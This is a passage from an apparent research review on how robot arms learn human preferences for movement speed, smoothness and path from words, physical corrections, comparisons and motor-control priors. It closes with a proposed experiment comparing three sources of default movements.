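The method also counters overconfidence by widening the prior, but only for features the person mentioned. If someone says "slower" while pulling the cup back and to the left, the robot can change its speed a lot but mostly keeps its path. In the duration example, "slower" might widen the prior's spread from 0.1 to 0.3, and the same push would then bring the duration to 1.6 seconds instead of 1.15.

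In a simulated arm task, the error in the learned weights was 0.044 with words and pushes and 0.102 with pushes alone. Words alone did just as well, but the simulated person's phrases mostly matched the robot's features. Fifteen non-expert users taught a simulated car to drive in a way the team had shown them. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't match any single feature. The average error was 0.46 with the full method, 0.57 with words alone and 0.58 with pushes alone. The users ranked the full method highest, though they didn't find it significantly easier to use.

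Recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took roughly three to six seconds, so a remark made during a two-second trip with the coffee would mainly help on the next trip. The designer supplies QuickLAP's starting weights and prior variances. A motor-control prior could provide them for speed and smoothness, but not for distance from the laptop.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) also combines words with movements. In its task, a robot arm delivers a coffee mug past a laptop and a person. Someone demonstrates a movement and gives an instruction, which may be as vague as "stay away". A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points to infer what the person wanted the robot to stay away from. It then lists the parts of the scene that matter, and training penalises the robot's scoring function if its output changes when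 irrelevant parts change.

The language model clarified 76.4% of the vague instructions correctly. With clear instructions, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method that also used language. The newer method describes the scene using only positions and angles, so it can't learn that someone wants the mug to move slowly.

Its default is the shortest path, which a movement model could improve on. People's hands often curve upwards when they pass things to each other, so compared with a straight line, an ordinary handover might look like a deliberate attempt to avoid the table. If the robot compared the demonstration with a typical human path instead, it would treat only the unusual part as a preference. The same comparison would work for timing. If the model predicts that a movement will take two seconds and the person takes four, they probably want the robot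 to be careful.

*Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) relies on words alone. A language model turns an instruction into a plan, a choice of controller settings and short programs that estimate how likely the person is to approve of each action. The robot multiplies these estimates by the probability that each action succeeds. Multiplying gives a plan with no chance of working a score of zero, whereas adding could let such a plan win because it pleased the person.

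Eighteen people, 16 of them with experience in robotics, received a screwdriver from a robot arm, and 94% preferred this system to one that considered only success. However, the instruction in that comparison was to point the handle towards the person, and a model of hand movement does not help with that. The evidence on pace is weaker. Half the participants chose the middle of three presets and half the fastest, but experienced users may be unusually comfortable with a fast robot.

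The starting point is a plan that is likely to succeed, with preset limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. A motor-control prior could replace these presets while staying within the safety limits. It would fit easily into the multiplication as an extra factor $e^{-\lambda(C - C_{\min})}$, which is 1 for the default movement and falls towards zero for worse ones.

People's preferences can also depend on where they are. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a user's remarks as written rules, each tied to a context such as the type of room or the lighting. Language models turn the rules that currently apply into weights on objectives such as speed and distance from people. Users can read and edit the rules, but they can't override the requirements to reach the goal and avoid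 collisions. The system controls a wheeled robot, but a robot arm could keep similar rules. A movement prior would then supply preferences for situations that no rule covers.

### Learning from comparisons

Comparing two movements is usually easier than demonstrating one, but it can be hard to say which is better when one is faster and the other is gentler. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let annotators name the qualities on which two recordings differ, such as speed, smoothness or carefulness, and choose the better recording on each. A network learns to score movements on any named quality, and the robot learns to achieve chosen scores.

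On four real tasks, this raised performance by an average of 38 percentage points over the next-best method. When setting a table, robots trained only on success and failure put things in the right places but often dropped the plates. For a task of moving toast to a plate, annotators made 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. This is some evidence that people care how a robot does a task, even when it gets done either way, though some labels may be synonyms or describe steps of the task.

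A movement model couldn't replace the mixed-quality demonstrations the robot starts from, because the robot also learns folding and gripping from them. But someone still has to choose the target scores when the robot runs, and a person who asks for coffee won't give a number for how careful it should be. A movement model could provide a starting value for speed or smoothness if engineers first checked how its cost function relates to the annotators' scores.

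The robot can also choose what to ask. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot first infers from a person's demonstrations which features they handled consistently and which they neglected. It keeps what it learned about the consistent features and uses a flat prior for the neglected ones. A language model helps identify irrelevant objects, whose weights stay near zero. The robot then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better, each time choosing the pair whose answer it expects to be most informative.

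In simulation, this improved the results by an average of 13% after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, both the new prior and a short explanation of what the robot was unsure about significantly improved what it learned. Participants found the questions easier to answer with the explanation but didn't significantly prefer having it.

The flat prior prevents overconfidence, but it gives the robot no guidance on a neglected feature until someone answers a question about it. If the researchers added duration to the features, a wide prior based on motor control would probably be better than a flat one, since people guiding a heavy arm by hand may well neglect its speed. The robot could then ask about durations of 1.5 and 2.5 seconds and skip those that hardly anyone would want.

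### Three sources of defaults

| Source | What it can supply | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstrations | Movements that worked on a real robot, including where to slow down for precision | Includes the operators' hesitations and the awkwardness of their equipment |
| A language model's common sense | Which objects are fragile, hot or private, and what an unusual request probably means | Has no reliable sense of seconds or newtons, and may miss a hazard |
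| Motor-control models | The shape of a speed profile, and how duration changes with distance and accuracy | Leaves out what objects are, and describes how people move, which may not be what they want |

Demonstrations can lack the regularities of human movement even when people produce them. *Human-Robot Shared Control for Humanized End-Effector Teleoperation* (2026) reports that operators of a remote-controlled robot commanded a roughly constant speed through bends. Their commands came closer to the speed-curvature power law only after software adjusted them. A robot that learned from the raw commands would carry the coffee too fast around bends or too slowly along straight stretches.

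Language models can judge movements, but they may depend on engineers to define the criteria. In *MAPL* (2026), a language model compares a four-legged robot's movements for smoothness using measurements supplied in its prompt, including the total change in the joint commands and the number of stumbles. Because the model is applying a definition of smoothness it was given, a motor-control formula could do part of the same job with less computation.

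Motor-control models are appealing because they are easy to inspect and can apply to new situations without new data. *Human Sensorimotor Model Adaptation to Account for Robot Accuracy and Speed Augmentation* (2026) calls them an "underexplored opportunity" for these reasons.

These sources fail in different enough ways that combining them makes sense. A language model could identify the laptop and the full cup, demonstrations could show where the gripper needs time, and a movement model could set the speed profile and a first guess at the duration. The designer would still need data to decide how much to trust each source.

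### Comparing the defaults directly

An experiment could put the three sources in competition:

1. Build three versions of the same robot arm's default. One uses the movement it learned from operators, one uses a duration and level of smoothness that a language model picks from a description of the scene, and one uses a motor-control model.
2. Add a fourth version that speeds up the operators' movement to match the motor-control model's duration.
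3. Apply the same safety constraints to all four.
4. Have people sit at a table and ask for coffee in several situations, such as with a half-full cup, with a full cup, and with a laptop in the way.
5. Ask them to choose between pairs of movements without telling them which is which. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 65–35 split, the experiment would need about 85 people for each pair.
6. Let each person correct the robot until they are satisfied, and record how many corrections they make and what they settle on.

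In the last step, researchers would test each prior's spread as well as its default. They could score a prior by the probability it gave to the movement the person finally chose. If the person settles on 1.05 seconds, a prior centred on 1 second scores 2.7 times as high with a spread of 0.1 as with a spread of 0.3. But if they settle on 2 seconds, the narrower prior scores about 600 million times lower than the wider one. An overconfident prior would therefore score badly even if its average guess was good.

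Nobody appears to have published this three-way comparison. The closest result is in *HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of scoring simulated humanoid robots as they imitated recorded human movements. A network trained on people's choices matched new choices 91% of the time, while average joint jerk matched them 72% of the time. A trained network also beat jerk in the earlier finding for computer animations. But the six annotators were doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics, who judged videos for balance, jitter and sliding feet. The result suggests that low jerk alone is a poor stand-in for human judgement of whole-body movement, but it doesn't show which default someone would want when a robot arm brings them coffee.
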